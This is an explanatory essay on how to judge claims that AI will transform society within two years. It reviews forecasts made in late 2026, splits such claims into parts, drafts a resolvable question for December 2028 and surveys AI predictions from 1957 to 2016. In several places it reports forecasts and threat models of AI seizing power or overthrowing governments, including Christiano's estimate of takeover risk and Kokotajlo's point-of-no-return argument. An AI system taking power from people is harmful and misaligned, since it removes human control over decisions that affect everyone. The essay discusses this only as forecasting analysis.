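# Will AI transform society within two years? How to judge a short deadline

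## What the two-year claim says and who makes it

A two-year claim is a forecast that, within about two years of being made, artificial intelligence (AI) will transform society or pass the point at which people can no longer prevent the transformation. Forecasters, researchers and company leaders made several claims of roughly this kind in November and December 2026. Two years from December 2026 is December 2028. Most of them argue that AI systems already do part of the research that produces better AI systems and will soon do nearly all of it. They expect progress then to become fast enough to produce superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task.

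The most detailed version of the claim comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. It became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which described a future in which superhuman AI changes the world more within a decade than the Industrial Revolution did. On 10 November 2026 the group moved its forecasts earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects faster progress than anyone else in the group, had given the first of these only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

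Three days later, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast on AI, published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He wrote that AI matching the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, which is beyond a two-year window, but thinks 2027 is plausible. Earlier in 2026, he would have said most of a decade.

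On 16 November Patel interviewed Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation, and had recently joined the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Christiano estimated about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development, and a risk nearer 10% than 1% that AI takes power from humanity in that time (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set no date when he said on a podcast released on 6 December that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). The singularity is a hypothetical turning point after which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control.

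Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks these dates are too early. He debated Kokotajlo on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil put the chance of a runaway acceleration of AI research over the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's middle estimate for the full automation of work is 2040. In September, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam had also expressed doubt that AI which improves AI will set off a sudden leap, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between the two sides. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of reaching the group's research milestone in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, but if nobody slows down, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

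These people disagree less than the word "sceptic" suggests. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed in their conversation that a 20% chance and a chance above 50% both call for a serious plan. Employment doesn't separate the two sides either, since Erdil works for a leading AI company and Christiano helps to oversee another. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, suspects that the alarm has a social cause. He thinks that the competitive culture of the San Francisco laboratories amplifies any worry about AI, and that the main dangers people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on schedule. This may explain why insiders believe the forecasts, but the forecasts could still be right.

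The forecasts are also not independent of one another. Lifland and colleagues say their biggest single source is a study in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged how fast research at the AI company Anthropic is moving. Patel cites the same study first in his essay, and thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for help in writing the essay. Mowshowitz counts Christiano's new estimate as another reaction to the METR study. Someone who hears three of these warnings within a week is probably hearing three interpretations of the same important new evidence.

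### The parts of a claim

A complete claim has six parts: an event, a time window, a probability, a mechanism that explains why the event would happen so soon, a condition, and a call to act. The AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026 has all six.

- The event is the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Roughly, a company has one when it would rather dismiss its human researchers and rely on AI than employ a team of the best human researchers in the world without AI.
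- The window runs to the end of 2027, about fourteen months from the date of the forecast.
- The probability is "likely", which is vague. For AI that can do all white-collar work the group gives numbers, 35–65%.
- The mechanism is feedback. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's study that AI already makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Better AI speeds up the research, and faster research yields better AI.
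- The condition is that nobody slows development substantially on purpose.
- The call to act is to pause the development of the most advanced AI, or at least to slow it a great deal. Ideally the whole industry would pause first and governments would then reach an international agreement.

Altman's remark has far fewer of these parts. The singularity has no agreed threshold, as Sanders points out, and "on the eve" gives neither a window nor a probability. Altman's earlier writing makes the date harder to pin down. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he declared that "the takeoff has started" and expected people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. It is hard to imagine anything happening by December 2028 that would contradict both statements. Altman's call to act is clearer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that he wants AI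 companies to agree on common limits to how fast AI may improve itself.

People who share a forecast can still want different things done about it. Christiano asks the companies to stop improving their training methods until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. The AI Futures Project wants a pause as soon as possible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants to "pace" development, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. These disputes depend on views about China, security and how hard AI is to control,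 so a reader can accept a forecaster's date and reject their policy, or the reverse.

### Three predictions in one

The event in a two-year claim is often a chain of events. The philosopher Dan Williams took the chain apart on 22 November. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes these predictions:

1. Within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, which will speed up AI progress dramatically.
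2. The faster progress will quickly produce superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live.

Automation could come without superintelligence following quickly. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the chance of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI and each advance speeds up the next. (Many writers call the underlying process recursive self-improvement, or RSI.) In the version Erdil describes, a company has a fixed stock of computer chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Better AI uses both more efficiently, which produces still better AI, until about ten years of progress have happened in six months. Erdil does not think the evidence for such a loop is strong enough to give it much weight. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than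 not that AI research becomes fully automated in 2027. He then expects a large acceleration, in which present weaknesses, such as AI's need for far more examples than a person needs, mostly disappear.

That acceleration would eventually lead to what the AI Futures Project calls top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. SAR is a narrower milestone because it concerns only AI research. A company could in principle have an SAR for years before it had TED-AI, but the group expects the gap to be short because it expects an intelligence explosion.

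Superintelligence, or something close to it, could also arrive without changing daily life soon. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect it to match people very soon but to take a very long time to transform the physical world. To bring out the disagreement, she supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. People who agree about every AI model built so far may still give answers as different as two and a hundred.

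Office work raises a similar problem, diffusion, which is the spread of a technology from its makers into ordinary use across the economy. Scott Alexander, another co-author of *AI 2027*, defines a "diffusion gap" in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years. On that estimate, even if AI able to do those jobs existed today, it would probably not be doing half of them when the two-year window ends in December 2028.

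A reader might give automation a 70% chance, superintelligence a 70% chance if automation happens, and rapid transformation a 70% chance if superintelligence happens. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The delays between steps also add up. If an SAR arrived at the end of 2027, only one year would remain for superintelligence to follow and for society to change.

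Some versions of the claim avoid the last delay because they are only about the point after which transformation is unavoidable. Mowshowitz lists several things a forecaster might be counting down to, including an AI system with particular abilities, an effect in the physical world, a point of no return after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and a takeover that everyone can see. Christiano warns about AI that could overthrow a government, and such a system might exist while shops and schools carry on as usual. Forecasts like these can come true sooner than forecasts of a changed society, but they are much harder to check.

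Williams is sceptical about the speed and scale of the change. But he concedes that the best sceptical arguments don't undermine its expected direction. They show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and social change more gradual. He also grants that none of these arguments is decisive, and concludes that the case for fast change deserves weight in public decisions.

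### Reading the numbers

To make a probability forecast is to estimate how likely an event is, rather than simply to predict that it will happen. Christiano's one in three means he thinks superintelligence is twice as likely not to arrive within the year as to arrive. If November 2027 passes without it, that alone won't show his forecast was wrong. The fair test is to collect many forecasts and check whether about a third of the events given a one-in-three chance happened.

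A median date is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It often differs from the most likely year. If a forecaster gives 30% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and the remaining 45% to later years or never, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. *AI 2027* took its title from the most likely year, although Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out, and other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, as Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. A distant median does not rule out an early event. For example, Erdil's median is 2040, but he gives 10–20% to the next three years.

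Forecasters arrive at such numbers in two ways. With the outside view, they judge a case by how similar cases turned out. This requires a set of earlier cases, called a reference class, and how often the event happened in that set, called the base rate. Williams starts with the outside view when he argues that a forecast of the largest and fastest change in history should begin with a low probability, because extraordinary things rarely happen. With the inside view, forecasters judge a case by its own causes and details, as the AI Futures Project does when it extends current trends in AI research.

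The outside view can mislead because it depends on which earlier cases a person picks, and AI that does research may have no close precedent. The inside view can mislead because it depends on a model of events that may be wrong in either direction. In August 2026, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that the group believes it saw in November. If the group is right about November, its earlier dates were too late, but an error that large is also a reason for caution about the dates that replaced them.

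It seems best to begin with the outside view, before the details of the present case have had time to persuade, and to adjust from there. A reader can judge a two-year claim in this order:

1. Rewrite the claim so that it can turn out wrong, with an event that someone can check and a closing date.
2. Look up the dates that earlier researchers set for thinking machines, and what became of them.
3. Do the same for short deadlines in other fields, including those that people met and those that people averted.
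4. Turn this history into a starting probability.
5. Check how recent short forecasts about AI have turned out.
6. Compare the claim with the expectations of expert panels, surveys and markets.
7. Work through the calculation behind the date.
8. Test the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.
9. Ask how quickly capable AI could change society.
10. Combine the findings into a probability, write it down with its date, and keep score.

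## Rewrite the claim so that it can turn out wrong

A forecast can turn out wrong only if people agree in advance on what would count against it. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others did this for the claim that AI will soon cause explosive economic growth, publishing their terms as *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The measure is US gross domestic product (GDP) per person, adjusted for inflation. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, GDP per person is at least 15% above its highest level from a year or more earlier. Otherwise, Moll's side wins. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, which is a fair bet if the chance of such growth is 20%.

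Most of the document deals with ways the bet could go wrong. The parties named the exact data series, which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes. They measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession does not count as a boom. If a figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, they wait for the bureau's third estimate. Later revisions do not reopen a settled bet. If the bureau drops the series, a neutral arbiter decides. The parties also agreed to count only humans in the population, in case official statistics one day include AI systems.

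Most forecasts don't need this much care, but any two-year claim should state its event, window, probability and condition, and name the published figure or the judge that will settle it.

### What the countdown is to

AI "timelines" can count down to a capability, a physical effect, a point of no return or a visible takeover. Mowshowitz lists two more events: AI taking over AI research, with people no longer involved in practice, and the death of every human. One person can give these events very different odds. For example, Mowshowitz thinks an SAR in 2027 is nearly as likely as not, while a point of no return that year is unlikely but realistic.

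*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses three broader stages. First a capability exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it. Then people use it widely in products and workplaces. Finally its effects on productivity, jobs or security become large enough to measure. Suppose a computer scientist expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people, by 2030, and an economist expects no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both could be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

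The dates can be much further apart than that. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap allows for the time it takes to put machines to work, but part is probably due to the wording, because small changes to survey questions about AI move the answers by a decade or more.

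Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected a much shorter delay. In *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), their median gap between AGI and the first year in which world GDP is 25% above every earlier year was about four years. If AGI arrived this month and the gap were exactly four years, the surge would come in late 2030, two years after the window closes. Only 63 people took part, and they were very uncertain. They gave a one-in-four chance that the gap would exceed 15 years and another one-in-four chance that the surge would come at least a year and a half before AGI.

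The point of no return could also come before any surge in growth. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that new technology raises growth only after companies have designed products, built factories and displaced established competitors. AI must also become cheaper than the workers it replaces. But seizing political power might take only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. As a historical parallel, he notes that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world growth did not pick up strongly until about 1850. He warns against leaning heavily on this analogy. He also accepts that the point of no return might come years after growth accelerates, but argues that growth is a poor guide to it in either case.

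There may also be a long gap earlier in the chain. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) observes that METR's study of Anthropic concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect slow progress often think the step from an SAR to TED-AI depends on other things, such as collecting data in other fields, and the study contains no evidence about that.

### Three measures of a transformed society

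Economic growth is the most common measure of transformation. Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as software with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. According to the background to a related Metaculus question, growth in world output rose about tenfold over that period, from roughly 0.1% a year to 1%. A tenfold rise from today's rate of about 3% would mean growth of about 30% a year. This is a demanding test, since forecasters on Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* gave only a 59% chance that growth would reach 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI.

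Governments publish growth figures regularly, so the growth test is easy to apply, but it would miss a loss of human control that came before a boom. It could also make the claim look false when ordinary life had greatly improved. According to Sanders, Altman expects AI to lower prices so much that GDP may fall while people's quality of life rises a lot.

The share of work that AI does is closer to what many people mean, but no statistical office publishes it, and the available substitutes can mislead. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025 at the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, gives an example from programming. AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's code by then, but its employees reported that AI made them only 20–40% faster. A forecast must also distinguish work that AI could do from work that employers have handed over to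 it.

Employment figures come out monthly and matter directly to people's lives. But they wouldn't show a transformation in which people keep their jobs because the law protects them, customers prefer people or new work appears. They also change for reasons unrelated to AI, as when employment fell steeply in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic.

Any measure changes the claim a little. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting websites need checkable criteria, and that these are usually narrower than what people mean by AGI. Narrower criteria are easier to meet, so the forecast dates are probably too early for the broader idea. Using economic growth as the measure carries the opposite risk, because it may require more change than the forecaster predicted.

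### Common faults

**The episode's title gives a shorter deadline than the interview does.** In November 2025 a popular podcast released an interview with Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google. The episode is The Diary Of CEO's *AI Expert* (2025), whose full title includes the words "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes!" In the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), the host asks whether AGI will arrive. Harris answers that it will, but that "it's not clear how long it will take", and that most people in the industry expect it in two to ten years. Two years is therefore the low end of a range that Harris attributes to other people. If AGI has not arrived by the end of November 2027, the title will look foolish, even though the result will be consistent with Harris's answer.

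The AI Futures Project's own November 2026 title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", has a milder form of the fault. It sounds more certain than the forecast below it, where Lifland and colleagues write "likely" and give a figure of 35–65%.

**The probability is missing.** Fortune (2026) reported in February that Amodei and Elon Musk had predicted that human-level AI could arrive "as early as this year". Nothing that happens in 2026 can prove this prediction wrong, because of the word "could". It fits both a 5% chance and a 60% chance, which call for very different preparations.

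**Readers mistake a scenario's date for its authors' median.** This happened with *AI 2027*, which is named after the year its authors considered most likely. In November 2025 they added a note to the scenario's website explaining that their medians were later. Two months later, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, that had compared the old most likely year with newer results based on medians. Some had also presented results based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view.

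The forecasts did move later, but by less than such a comparison suggests. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. If "2028" means the middle of that year, as the group assumes, the delay was about two and a half years. Measuring from 2027 instead makes it look like three and a half. Lifland's median moved by about three and a half years, from 2031 to the start of 2035. These shifts don't show whether the events in the scenario happened on time.

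**The singularity has no measurable threshold.** No observation could show which of the following descriptions is right. In 2025 Altman wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns, and that the singularity "happens bit by bit". Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, later told an audience at Stanford that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in its "foothills" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Then, in December 2026, Altman described humanity as on the eve of the singularity.

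Careful forecasters run into the same difficulty. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had been using AI's time horizon to predict when AI would be able to take over all of a leading company's programming. The time horizon is the length of task that AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, they admitted that they did not know what time horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. They came to prefer another measure, how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

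**A vague condition can excuse a failed forecast.** The AI Futures Project's forecast of an SAR assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Some such condition is fair, because the group is calling for a pause and it would be odd to mark its forecast wrong if governments took that advice. But companies postpone projects for many reasons, and after a failed forecast almost any delay could pass for a "substantial" slowdown. Defining the slowdown beforehand would prevent this. If a slowdown then meets the definition, the forecast counts as neither a success nor a failure; otherwise, it is judged as usual.

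### A question for December 2028

Redwood Research's essay turns a vague claim into one that can be tested. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The company often calls this level of ability a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The essay takes the phrase to mean that AI could do virtually all AI research without human help, virtually all the remote scientific work of most individual companies and laboratories, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously has none of these abilities by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed.

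Anthropic's wording varied between "we expect" and "could", so the essay assumes a probability of about 50%. Its author's own estimate was about 6%. The essay names Anthropic's employees as best placed to judge whether AI has automated AI research, because outsiders may not see the strongest models for some time. It also works backwards to earlier signs, so that people can learn something before the deadline. For instance, if the forecast was on course, AI should have made research engineers about five times as fast by September 2026.

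The same method works on a claim like "We have two years before everything changes", made in December 2026. "Everything changes" is about society, so the event should belong to the last of the three stages Sarma and colleagues describe. The United States is a sensible place to look, because it has several of the leading AI companies and publishes economic figures quickly. The growth test can come from MacAskill and Moll's bet. An economy growing at 2% a year takes about seven years to grow by 15%, so few people would deny that an economy that grew that much in one year had been transformed.

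A second test should cover the case in which AI replaces workers on a large scale without a boom. It requires the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs to fall by ten percentage points without a fall in output. The output condition is needed because a severe recession could reduce employment as much, but would normally reduce output too.

The publication dates matter as well. Figures for the last quarter of 2028 will not appear until early 2029, so a question that closes in December must rely on the quarter before. The result is the *December 2028 question*:

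> Will US official statistics published by 31 December 2028 show that the economy has changed, because of AI or anything else, in at least one of these two ways?

- **Growth:** in some quarter from the end of 2026 to July–September 2028, real GDP per person is at least 15% above its highest level up to a year earlier.
- **Employment:** the share of people aged 25 to 54 in work, averaged over September to November 2028, is at least ten percentage points lower than in the same months of 2026, while real GDP per person in July–September 2028 is no lower than two years before.
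- **Sources:** the Bureau of Economic Analysis for GDP and the Bureau of Labor Statistics for employment, using the latest figures on the closing date. If a month is missing, the average uses the others.
- **Condition:** none. If people slow AI down and neither change occurs, the answer is no.

The question doesn't assume anything about whether AI development slows down, because someone planning a career or a budget needs to know what will happen, including how people respond to warnings. Someone deciding whether to support a pause needs to know the chance of the same event if nobody slows down. That version could define a slowdown as any law, government order or joint commitment by the leading companies that stops or caps the training of more capable models for at least six months of the two years.

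The answer could be "no" in December 2028 even if AI were doing nearly all AI research by then, or if humanity had passed a point of no return without any sign of it in the statistics. A forecaster who means one of those things should ask a separate question. For AI research, it could be whether METR, or another outside evaluator with access to a leading company, has publicly judged by the same date that the company has an SAR. That question is harder to settle, because a company might refuse access or keep its best system secret, but it is much closer to what the AI Futures Project has predicted.

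## Look up earlier dates set for thinking machines, 1957 to 2016

Once a two-year claim names a clear event and a deadline, a reader can compare it with earlier forecasts of the same kind. Computer scientists have been setting dates for thinking machines since the 1950s. Many of those dates passed without such machines being built, and critics often cite the failures against new deadlines. But some of the famous forecasts were more cautious than the usual quotations suggest, one may have been made up, and nearly all of them allowed decades.

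### Simon, Good and Minsky

Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, and Allen Newell, a fellow pioneer of AI, made some of the best-known early predictions. Simon delivered them on 14 November 1957 at a banquet for operations researchers, who use mathematics to help organisations make decisions. In the talk, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), Simon announced that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". One example was a program that the two of them had written with J. C. Shaw to find proofs of mathematical theorems. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the four predictions Simon then made for the next ten years:

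- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

The chess prediction took forty years to come true instead of ten, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The second prediction is harder to date because people can disagree about which theorems are important. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, surely qualifies, but it was proved with AI only in November 2026. The last two predictions had no agreed test.

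In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original texts of many early forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that the surrounding passage is milder. Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem-solving, and services that depend on meeting people face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI. But the context seems to soften Simon's forecast about jobs more than his forecast about ability. He was distinguishing what machines could do from what employers would use them for, and his claim about what they could do had not come true by 1980.

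More than sixty years before *AI 2027*, the mathematician and codebreaker I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines. He kept changing the date he predicted for it.

| Forecast made in | What Good expected | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain", if anyone built one within a century | 20 years ahead, multiplied or divided by 1½ (1972 to 1989) |
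| 1962 | Machines that design better machines, and an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity | More likely than not before the end of the century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

Between 1959 and 1970, Good's central date moved from 1979 to 1994, which put the machine 24 years away instead of 20. The wording may explain part of the shift, since an ultraintelligent machine is a more demanding target than a useful artificial brain.

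Good offered these dates tentatively. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he introduced 1978 with the words "For what it is worth" and allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. If it did, he thought, machines would still translate languages and write poetry at great speed, but most of the results would seem uninspired. That fairly describes the chatbots of the early 2020s. By 1970 he also had a reason for concern that did not depend on the date. He argued that even a small chance of such a machine arriving soon was worth discussing, because the consequences would be enormous (quoted in Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

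Marvin Minsky, who helped to found AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave vaguer deadlines. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime"; he died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that deadline passed in the 1990s.

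### The quotation in *Life* magazine

The shortest of the famous early deadlines was attributed to Minsky in November 1970. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in "from three to eight years". The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then start to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that.

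Of the early forecasts, this one most resembles a two-year claim, but it is doubtful evidence. Minsky denied saying it. According to the historian Pamela McCorduck, he wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who helped lead the robot project, said Darrach described the robot rolling down a hall even though the team never demonstrated anything to him. The team was changing computer systems throughout his visit, Raphael said.

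The article also misspells the robot Shakey's name as "Shaky" and calls the mathematician Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach reports that the robot could travel about the moon for months without direction from Earth, but the historian Daniel Crevier wrote that it could barely get along a straight corridor.

Muehlhauser doesn't think this evidence settles what Minsky believed in 1970. He did not find a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky later recalled sharing the view of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent machine would take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky saying so is from 1981. McCarthy was already giving a range of five to five hundred years in 1972. Darrach may have made up the quotation or exaggerated a real remark. Either way, it would be a mistake to count the quotation as a short deadline that an expert set and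 missed. The same caution applies to the article's claim that many of the other AI researchers said "give us 15 years".

### What other researchers expected

The optimists were famous, but they were not typical. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI estimated when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. Muehlhauser gives the results as follows:

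- 27% expected it within 20 years.
- 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years.
- 42% expected it to take more than 50 years.

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Donald Michie, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, reported the survey in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). In *Michie Survey*, the research group AI Impacts says almost all participants expected a wait of more than 20 years, which does not fit the 27%. The difference probably comes from people who answered "20 years", which could mean a limit or a rough date, but it matters little here. The first group was wrong by 1992 and the second by 2022, while the largest group was right to expect a wait of more than 50 years. The survey is weak evidence about the whole field, because Michie says little about how it was done and the participants don't seem to have stated how confident they were.

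Some prominent people had given reasons for doubt much earlier. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different kind of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable job. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, turned out to work roughly that way. In 1963 he thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique of the field in 1965, and Muehlhauser finds it largely correct and its reasons roughly right.

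Muehlhauser also tried to guess what he would have believed at the time. He thinks that if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have accepted their view. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have come closer to Shannon's. His guess is unreliable because he made it in hindsight, but it suggests that a careful outsider could have found good arguments against the optimists' view.

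After about 1973, few AI researchers discussed human-level AI as something to expect in the medium term. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. One search of the literature found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI, or something like it, published between 1971 and 1992.

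### Fifteen to twenty-five years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. They used a collection of 257 published predictions, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster had given a range. The date was 16 to 25 years after the prediction in 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

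Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that experts' dates were indistinguishable from everyone else's became a popular reason for ignoring experts, but it rested on a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016), she explained that they had apparently used a column headed "expert authority", which recorded how a forecaster had arrived at the date. An expert who gave an argument could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts could be counted as an expert. Exactly 62 predictions carried the label, and Sotala agreed that this must have happened. Five people, including Good, appeared in both groups, and Darrach's *Life* article was counted as an expert prediction.

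Armstrong then supplied new figures, with the forecasters sorted by occupation:

| Forecasters | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Researchers who were trying to build AGI chose the nearer range twice as often as other AI researchers, although Armstrong warned that the data are very sparse. They may have known more, or people who expected AGI soon may have been more likely to work on it. The same doubt applies to forecasts from people inside AI companies today.

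The cluster remained after the correction, but it is easy to read too much into it. Some of its predictions could still come true, such as one made in 2010 for 2030. The collection is also less varied than it looks. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a cleaned-up version came from the first AI scientists, one close circle of futurists, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

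One popular explanation for why forecasts cluster around twenty years is that this is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but late enough that nobody will check the date during the forecaster's career. This does not explain a two-year claim, because Kokotajlo and his colleagues will find out very soon whether they were right.

### A five-year claim about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who did some of the most important early work on neural networks, gave a much shorter timeline at a conference in Toronto in 2016. He said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

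Both periods are now over, and hospitals still employ and train radiologists. In May 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Software has matched radiologists at some narrow tasks, such as finding one kind of abnormality in one kind of scan. But radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and compare scans with medical records, so hospitals had reasons to keep them while using the software. Hinton was partly right about what the software could do, but his advice about training radiologists assumed that the profession would change just as fast.

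### What the early forecasters got wrong

Simon allowed ten years for his chess champion, Good about twenty for his artificial brain, and Minsky a generation. They had to guess how decades of research would go on problems that nobody had yet identified. Someone who forecasts a transformation within two years is claiming that most of this work is already done, and the old failures are little direct evidence about whether that is true. They do show that expertise and confidence don't make a forecast reliable, since the founders of the field knew more about AI than almost anyone else at the time and several were wrong by decades.

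Early researchers' best-known mistake was about chess. Many believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that chess was as good a place as any to discover them. If so, a machine that played like a champion would be close to thinking like a person. But Deep Blue became the strongest player in the world without being able to do anything else.

This rested on a wrong idea of which tasks are hard. Computers could already do calculations that only highly skilled people could manage, so it seemed reasonable to expect that they would soon do what any child can do. Michie explained in 1973 that everyone is a grandmaster at finding their way around a room and handling objects, but they practised so long ago that the skill feels simple.

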